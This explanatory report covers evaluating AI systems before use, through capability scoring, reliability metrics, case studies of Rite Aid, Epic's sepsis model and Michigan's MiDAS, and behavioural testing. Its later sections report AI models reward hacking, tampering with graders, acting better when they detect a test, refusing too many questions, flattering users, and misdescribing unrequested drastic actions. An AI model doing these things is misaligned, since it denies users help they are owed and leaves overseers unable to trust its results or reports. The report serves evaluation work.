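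In newer runs of the Remote Labor Index, researchers gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes how one agent does the work and another criticises it as a demanding client would, until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The researchers added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

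If the airline's agent scores badly, better tools or instructions might fix the problem more cheaply than a better model. If the airline rejected AI for a task a year ago, it should ask whether it tested the model properly. When it decides whether to release the agent, it needs the score of the configuration it can afford to run. If a critic loop raises the score to 97% but the airline won't pay for the loop, that score isn't relevant to the decision, because customers will never use that version.

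### Grading the results

Refunds are fairly easy to grade because the database shows where the money went, but freelance work is harder. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists often failed because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Instead, their evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports agreement of 94.4%.

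The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI grader. It adjusted the grader until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The grader then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how newer models' work can mislead a grader. It included an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed, which a grader could notice only by opening the 3D file.

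The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use it to help choose between them, but not to judge whether either was good enough. An airline that uses an AI grader should therefore recheck it against human verdicts whenever the airline changes the model being tested, even if the grader stays the same.

### How much 200 cases can show

Suppose the agent succeeds on 180 of the 200 requests, or 90%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of cases. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. At 1,000 requests a day, the agent would mishandle between about 60 and 140.

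The airline would need four times as many requests to halve the margin. Running the same 200 requests five times each would not halve it, because repeats measure how much the agent varies on those requests without testing it on any others. If a new version scores 93% on a fresh set of 200, the margin on the difference between the two versions' scores is between 5 and 6 points, so the 3-point gain could easily be luck.

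A success rate for single runs can also make an agent look more reliable than it is over repeated runs. Suppose a travel agency cancels a group booking and sends the airline eight refund requests. If the airline's AI agent has an independent 90% chance of handling each request correctly, the chance that it gets all eight right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success and that the runs are independent. An agent could also average 90% by always succeeding on nine requests out of ten and always failing on the tenth. If the airline ran each request eight times, 90% of the requests would pass all eight runs. Both agents have the same average score, so the airline has to run each request several times to find out which one it has.

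### Two agents that score 50%

The difference is easier to see with weaker agents. Suppose half the test requests concern cancelled flights and half concern partly used tickets. One agent always gets the cancelled flights right and the partly used tickets wrong. Another has a 50% chance of getting any request right. Both score 50% on average, but the airline could already use the first agent by sending all partly used tickets to employees. No such rule would make the second agent usable, which would also treat customers with identical claims differently.

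Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency. They run each task several times, call the share of successful runs p, calculate (2p − 1)² for each task and average the results. For the predictable agent, p is always 1 or 0, so the score is 1. For the random agent, p is 0.5, so the score is 0. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.64.

These values assume many runs, but the Princeton study used five per task. In five runs, a random agent will often succeed four times or only once by luck, so it would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. An agent that always fails would score a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

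### Accuracy and reliability in fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 corrected airline tasks. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

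The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety, which covers rule-breaking and its severity, is reported separately. The ranges below come from Princeton University's tracker. All the measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | What it captures | Lowest to highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of tasks completed correctly | 16.7%–80.0% |
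| Outcome consistency | Same result when the task is repeated | 0.55–0.87 |
| Sequence consistency | Same actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
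| Overall reliability | Average of the three groups of measures | 0.69–0.87 |

The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

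The overall score needs careful reading, though. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores, so reliability does rise with accuracy. It has less room to rise partly because weak agents already score high. The least accurate agent failed five tasks in six, but because it failed so consistently, it scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other agents.

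The individual measures are more useful to a deployer. An airline might plan to have its agent pass a case to an employee whenever the agent's confidence is low. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Discrimination measures this, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent in the study scored 0.54. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence did not help identify failed runs, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could be used this way, with modest success. Until its own tests show that the agent is less confident when it is wrong, the airline is better off with a fixed rule, such as the $500 limit.

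Rewording an instruction often hurt performance more than breaking a tool. Most of the newest models still performed well with reworded instructions on the airline tasks, where only a few actions are possible, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. If an airline's test requests are all worded "I would like a refund", it should add some worded "I want my money back".

The study is a limited guide to buying a system today. Its airline tests included only 26 tasks, the researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they tested no models released since mid-2026. The researchers also chose settings that made the models vary as little as possible where the developer allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. Their distinction between assistants and autonomous systems does not depend on the particular models. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably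 may be useful to an employee who checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

### Comparing the agent with people

Whether 90% is good enough also depends on how well the airline handles refunds now. It can give the same 200 requests to its employees and have someone grade both sets of results without knowing who produced them. If the employees get 85% right, the agent may be an improvement, provided its mistakes are no more costly than theirs.

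Every project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a professional's finished work, which makes this comparison possible. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

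Some of the early rise came from better elicitation. The first agents had at most $30 per project, while later ones had $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and also had the critic. Scale Labs publishes no margin of error, but for a score of 41.3% on 240 projects it would be about 6 points. Fable 5.2's lead over the other models in Anthropic's table is far larger. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%, is about one project.

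The airline can learn very little about refunds even from the 41.3%, because the index excludes work that involves direct contact with clients, such as customer service. A design studio would learn more, but not much about its own speciality, because the 240 projects cover 23 categories, or about ten each on average. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, and their early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

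The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates were no lower on tasks that take humans longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The studio therefore also cannot assume that AI will manage its short jobs and fail at its long ones.

The studio would also have to pay someone to find out which two projects in five were acceptable. The index can still help it decide which models to try, and the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is a good reason to repeat any test that an older model failed. To learn whether a model can do the studio's own work, the studio could give it the original briefs from 50 recent commissions and ask the people who approved the human versions to judge the results.

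### Ability, inclination and attack

A high score does not show how a system will use its ability. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates to match the voter's politics. If every name on such a list were correct, it would pass a test of factual accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

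Capability tests also usually assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. In late October 2026, a video probably altered with AI accused a Texas Senate candidate of sexual misconduct, and the claim looked like part of a Russian disinformation campaign. When the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about it, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. When AFP asked later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers. They could answer correctly once reliable sources were available, but until then most of what they could find came from the people spreading the lie.

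## Harm from systems whose accuracy was not measured before use

An airline that has tested its refund agent on 200 requests can estimate how often the agent will handle a request wrongly. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had no such estimate when it began using facial recognition on shoppers, according to the regulator that took it to court. Many hospitals relied on a supplier's accuracy figure for a tool that warns of sepsis. Michigan used an automated system to accuse unemployed people of fraud for nearly two years, and only afterwards counted how often the accusations had been wrong.

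### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from a complaint filed in federal court by the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid's employees built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from blurry camera stills or phone pictures. Cameras photographed everyone who walked in. When the software scored a face as similar enough to a picture on the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people on the list, employees were told to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

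The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never tested the technology's accuracy before using it and never asked its first vendor whether anyone else had. Rite Aid had reason to ask, because in the contract the vendor declined to vouch for the product's accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid started with a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again obtained no test results, although the FTC says it knew or should have known about the false alerts by then.

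Even a careful pilot with a short list of pictures could have had a lower rate of false matches than the full programme, because the software compares each shopper with every picture on the list. If it confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, it would wrongly flag about one shopper in 5,000 with a list of 200 pictures, and one in 50 with a list of 20,000.

Nobody knows what share of Rite Aid's facial recognition alerts were false. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of them, but did record thousands of false matches. Other errors were obvious from the location. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. A store in the Bronx added another picture in May 2020, and by July it had set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes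 for fewer than 3% of those alerts, all of them "bad match".

Employees acted on alerts like these by following shoppers, searching them, accusing them in front of family or coworkers, and making them leave without their medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distressed. They called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC also reports that alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more often false. It does not estimate how many people the false matches harmed.

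Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended more than three years earlier. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court ruled on whether they were true. The claim that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it therefore remains an allegation. It is a strong one, though, because the FTC investigated the company and quotes its contracts and internal presentations, and because Rite Aid did not mention an accuracy test in its statement.

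The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), a settlement that a federal judge signed in February 2024, barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its website for five years. It also required the company to delete the shoppers' pictures and any algorithms derived from them. Before using any other system that tracks shoppers by their physical traits, Rite Aid would have to test it on consenting volunteers, in conditions like those in its stores. The company would have to measure the error rate, check whether it varied by race, sex, age or disability, and repeat the test every year. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), when the ban had more than three years left.

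A much smaller test would have exposed the fault. Each alert generally showed the watchlist picture and the shopper's picture together. Rite Aid could have run the system for a week without sending alerts to the stores, and had two people compare the pictures in 200 alerts, about a day's work. Blurry pictures would have left some cases undecided. Counting the alerts for each watchlist picture would have taken even less work, and would have revealed alerts for one person at 130 stores across the country in five days, which could not all be correct.

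### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model had an accuracy figure from Epic Systems, the company that sold it. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's electronic records software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and quick treatment saves lives. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

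Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it scored 18% of all patients high enough for an alert.

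The two AUC figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers counted different things as success. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan IHPI) that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2024) reports that a later Michigan study used only data from before patients received any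 tests or treatment, and found the model no better than chance.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts, would suit doctors and nurses better. But a higher threshold would still miss every patient the model missed at the lower one. The Michigan study used a threshold of 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes as Epic's own recommendation.

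### Why seven alerts in eight were false

The abstract of the 2021 validation study contains enough numbers to work out what happened to every patient:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who get an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not get one, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. A doctor who receives an alert also needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the patient has sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%.

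A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but it applies to a very large group. Out of 1,000 patients, about 70 have sepsis and 930 do not. The model finds 33% of the 70, which is 23 people, and wrongly flags 17% of the 930, which is 158. In general, if p is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

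If a model detected sepsis in all 70 patients but had the same specificity, more than two-thirds of its alerts would still be false, because the 158 false alerts would remain. At a sensitivity of 33%, the specificity would have to be about 97.5% for half the alerts to be correct. If half the patients had sepsis, two-thirds of the original model's alerts would be correct. A supplier therefore cannot tell a hospital how many alerts will be false without knowing how common sepsis is among that hospital's patients. The same calculation applies to systems that look for shoplifters among shoppers or fraud among benefit claims.

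### Missed warnings and harm to patients

The model did not necessarily harm all 1,709 patients who had no alert, because doctors were also looking for sepsis and often found it first. The researchers found that the model flagged only 183 patients (7% of those with sepsis) who had not received antibiotics in time. That number limits how much the model could have helped, but it is a poor measure of the harm it did.

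False alerts take up time and may lead staff to ignore the next one, and a missing alert may reassure a doctor who would otherwise have looked again. Nobody has measured how many deaths, if any, these effects cause. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments, where the hospital system had introduced the same version of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan results came out. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers could not assess whether patients fared any worse. Some hospitals reported success with the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

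Epic tested its model, but some hospitals relied on Epic's accuracy figure and did not measure the model's accuracy themselves before using it. Researchers describe this as common, but unless a particular hospital has said it skipped the test, that is only an inference.

The test would have been fairly small. A hospital with Michigan's sepsis rate would need around 1,500 stays to see about 100 patients with sepsis, and Michigan's hospitals had that many stays in less than two weeks. With 100 such patients, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 33% would be about 9 percentage points, which is wide but narrow enough to show that the model was missing more than half of the patients with sepsis. Most of the work would have been establishing which patients had sepsis.

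### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had all done this. The new version outperformed the old one on every measure at every site. This time the results also broadly agreed with Epic's own, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The table compares the sites at the score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

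| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score threshold | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC and the best specificity, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. The hospitals' thresholds also differ a great deal. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than the intended 60% of cases. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and a national average would hide the fact that 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before they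 had one.

These figures count each patient once, which makes a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes look more accurate than it is in use. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. The separate-score results are closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse has to decide what to do about one score at a time. In the four health systems, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours.

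More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Until August 2015, the program decided many fraud cases without an employee checking them. People it labelled as fraudsters had to repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty, according to the Wisconsin Law Review. The state also took money from their wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

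Michigan later reviewed the decisions itself. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had referred to an investigator, about 44,000 in total. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-decided cases, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

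The fraud allegations in this period involved 49,910 people, some in more than one case. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000. The state said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It later agreed to a further $20 million settlement, which people had waited nearly nine years for.

According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS had treated a discrepancy as proof of dishonesty. In other cases there had been no overpayment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases that had involved staff, traced 72% of the reversals to the practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. With this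 method, someone who earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven, appears to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

The official finding covers the decisions, not what anyone did before launch, so the missing test is only inferred from the failure, which is the weakest grade of evidence. MiDAS may even have been tested and done well. The Wisconsin Law Review reports that the vendor said the system worked as the state intended. MiDAS would have passed a test of whether it averaged wages correctly, but it would quickly have failed one that checked whether the people it flagged had committed fraud.

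Checking ten cases would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. If 85% of the findings were wrong, the chance of finding fewer than five errors in a random sample of ten is about one in 700. An investigator could have done the check in perhaps a week by telephoning the ten claimants and asking their employers for weekly wages. The agency could have used old claims for this before MiDAS sent anyone a letter.

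The agency also had warnings once MiDAS was running. The backlog of appeals of all kinds, which had started to build up before MiDAS, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't, so that is not the error rate for all cases, but it was a good reason to check some of the cases that had not been appealed.

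### Testing on the deployer's own data

Rite Aid allegedly had no accuracy figure, many hospitals had only the supplier's, and Michigan has published none from before the launch of MiDAS. They apparently lacked local validation, the testing of a bought system on the deployer's own data and users before relying on it. They were also slow to learn from errors afterwards. Rite Aid's employees recorded no outcome for most alerts, and Michigan kept issuing fraud findings while appeals accumulated.

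Tracking errors after launch cannot fully replace testing before launch, because some errors leave no record. A shopper or claimant whom the software wrongly accuses may complain. But when a sepsis model misses a patient, it produces no alert, so a hospital that reviews only its alerts will not count the error.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested version 2 of the sepsis model before deciding whether to use it (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, then ran it for five and a half months. The model scored every adult in the hospital, but no clinician saw the scores. The researchers then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 later encounters, including those of patients the model had not flagged.

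The same scores gave an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. At one possible threshold, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition it was trained on, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC under that definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test were counted, because ordering the test is an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The hospital group could consider these results before any nurse received an alert.

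Accuracy measurements are less trustworthy once a hospital's sepsis alerts are live. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and a false alarm can then be recorded as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

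## Behavioural evaluations: what the system does by default

A behavioural evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it could act in more than one way. An airline's refund agent, for example, can mention a cash refund or wait for the customer to ask, and it can check the flight record or rely on the customer's account. A sepsis model, by contrast, only produces scores, so a hospital that has measured the model's accuracy on local patients already knows a good deal about what it will do.

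### Too little and too much

A tendency such as caution helps an agent handle refunds up to a point, beyond which more of it does harm, whereas better arithmetic never makes the agent worse at the task.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of uncertain questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more false answers. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the trade-off between refusals and false answers remains. A traveller who wants the size limit for a cabin bag would probably accept an occasional wrong answer in exchange for fewer refusals, but one who asks whether a country will admit her without a visa would rather the agent sent her to the embassy.

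Agreeableness works the same way. An agent that never backs down will keep refusing a customer who has just produced the cancellation notice, while one that backs down too easily will pay customers just because they keep complaining. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered and agreed with users too readily.

The agent that offered vouchers without mentioning cash showed too little initiative. An agent shows too much if a customer asks about a seat and it notices a cancelled flight in her history and immediately refunds it. She may have wanted a later flight instead.

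### A band with two edges

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this idea into a formula. They illustrate it with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A timid model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a model somewhere in between makes the best choice. Each test question therefore has a band, and a model does well on it if its tendency falls inside. The chance of success is:

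P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on a scale from about −3 to +3, and l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0. The first σ falls towards zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second when it has too much. The number a sets how steep the edges are, and A scales the curve so it peaks at 1.

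For a band from −1 to +2 and a basic steepness of 1 (which the paper increases for narrower bands), a model in the middle of the band always succeeds. A model on either edge succeeds about 55% of the time, and one a full point outside the band succeeds about 14% of the time. If the upper edge is infinite, the second σ is always 1 and the formula reduces to the standard one for ability, in which more ability never lowers the chance of success.

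The researchers tried this on twelve models and four tendencies: preferring red over blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and answering questions without knowing anything about the subject. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each tendency, keeping them easy so that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency more than a lack of knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 mark the band for each question. Then they ran every model with no instructions and with seven instructions that pushed it in either direction to varying degrees.

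Without instructions, the models differed widely. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale, while Llama 3.3 from the same company scored +0.78. With instructions, most models moved roughly as far as they were told to. The airline's instructions can therefore shift the agent a long way from the behaviour its developer measured.

The researchers also checked whether tendencies help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions about short passages. For half of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer, and the right response was to say so. A program predicted each result from the abilities that the question required. Adding the question's band for overconfident answering raised the program's AUC (the measure from the sepsis studies, where 0.5 is guessing) by about 0.02, from roughly 0.68 to 0.69 or 0.70. On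 six existing benchmarks not designed around tendencies, the gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen. There was no reliable gain on benchmarks it had seen.

These are small improvements to a weak predictor. But each question had one right answer, and ability probably decides whether a system gets most of them right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more for agents that work on long tasks or deal with people, but they have not yet tested this.

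The band is also harder to locate than the formula makes it look. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, with 8,376 questions that an AI model wrote to fit intended bands. A second AI model, which saw the questions without the intended answers, placed both edges exactly where the first had in 30.5% of cases and within one level in 83.2%, but one level is a large difference on a seven-level scale. An airline would do better to write bands for its own cases than to look up a model's general score for caution.

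### Writing down the behaviour

"The agent should be open with customers" is too vague to grade against. The airline could instead write that when it has cancelled a flight, the agent must say in its first reply that the customer can have a cash refund, and must not issue the refund until the customer chooses it. An agent breaks this rule if it waits to be asked about a refund or if it refunds a customer who wanted to be rebooked.

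The grading rule should not require the grader to guess at motives. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as cheating any action that goes outside the task or breaks its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, had to make a finer distinction for AI agents that write code. Vaid classed code as cheating if it recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, but as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the tests.

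### Situations that leave the choice open

A scripted scenario gives the system an ordinary job with an unmentioned chance to break the rule. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a check, work out the answer from stray information nearby, or tamper with the grading code. For the airline, the scripted customer might write "My flight's been cancelled, what happens now?" If she writes "Can I have cash?", she has made the choice for the agent. If she writes "Skip the checks, nobody will know", she is acting as an attacker, and the result belongs in the red-teaming report.

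As in the capability test, the scripts also have to include customers who are owed nothing, such as one who cancelled a non-refundable ticket herself.

AI models can now do much of the slow work of writing hundreds of test scripts. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to test another. A human tester writes a seed, a short description of a situation. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation, plays the customer, and makes up the results when the system under test uses a tool. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. The current edition, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 seeds.

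Most of the skill lies in making the seeds believable, partly because some models recognise a test and behave better in it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its researchers added specific names and places, cut phrases implying that nobody was watching, and moved the opportunity for bad behaviour later in the conversation, among routine material. After these changes, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had requested. The researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. The airline should therefore count only the runs in which the agent looked up the cancelled flight, since an agent that never found out about the cancellation has a different problem.

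The same release compared models from several developers on 181 seeds, with two auditors and three judges. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic steps on their own initiative. Grok 4 stood out for taking such steps and then misdescribing them when questioned. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds give a model an opportunity for the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. An airline can use the scores to choose between suppliers, but not to estimate a violation rate.

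Bloom is closer to what a deployer needs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that takes one behaviour the tester chooses, generates scenarios for it, and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. They found that its scores correlated strongly with their own judgements. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026, and that Petri 3.0 has included Bloom since then. Petri 3.0 also has an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with a system's real instructions and scaffold. An airline that uses any of these tools should still connect the agent to a copy of its own bookings database, since an auditor that makes up bookings as it goes along may contradict itself.

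An airline with a year of chat records can also replay real conversations. It takes each one up to the point where the customer first explains the problem, removes names and card numbers, and lets the new agent write the next reply. These conversations also show how often each situation comes up. The method works for only one reply, because the customer's next message in the record responds to what the old agent or employee wrote. To test later replies, the airline needs an AI model to play the customer, which makes the test partly scripted again.

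### How often, and how badly

The airline then runs the scenarios many times. If the agent breaks the rule in 1% of runs, a test of 200 runs has a 13% chance of showing no violations. With 2,000 runs, the airline can expect about 20 violations, enough to see what they have in common.

A violation rate applies only to the situation tested, so the number of violations also depends on how often that situation occurs. If 50 of the airline's 1,000 daily requests concern cancelled flights, and the agent fails to mention cash in 1% of those, it misleads one customer every two days on average. If it skips the flight record in 1% of all requests, it does so ten times a day. Replayed conversations help here because they show how many requests concern cancelled flights.

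The airline also needs to know how severe each breach is. Suppose one version of the agent doesn't mention cash until its second message in 2% of runs, and the affected customers lose an average of $5 by accepting vouchers too early. Another version sends $400 to the wrong person's card in 0.2% of runs. At 1,000 requests a day, the first version does $100 of harm a day and the second does $800, although the second breaks the rules a tenth as often.

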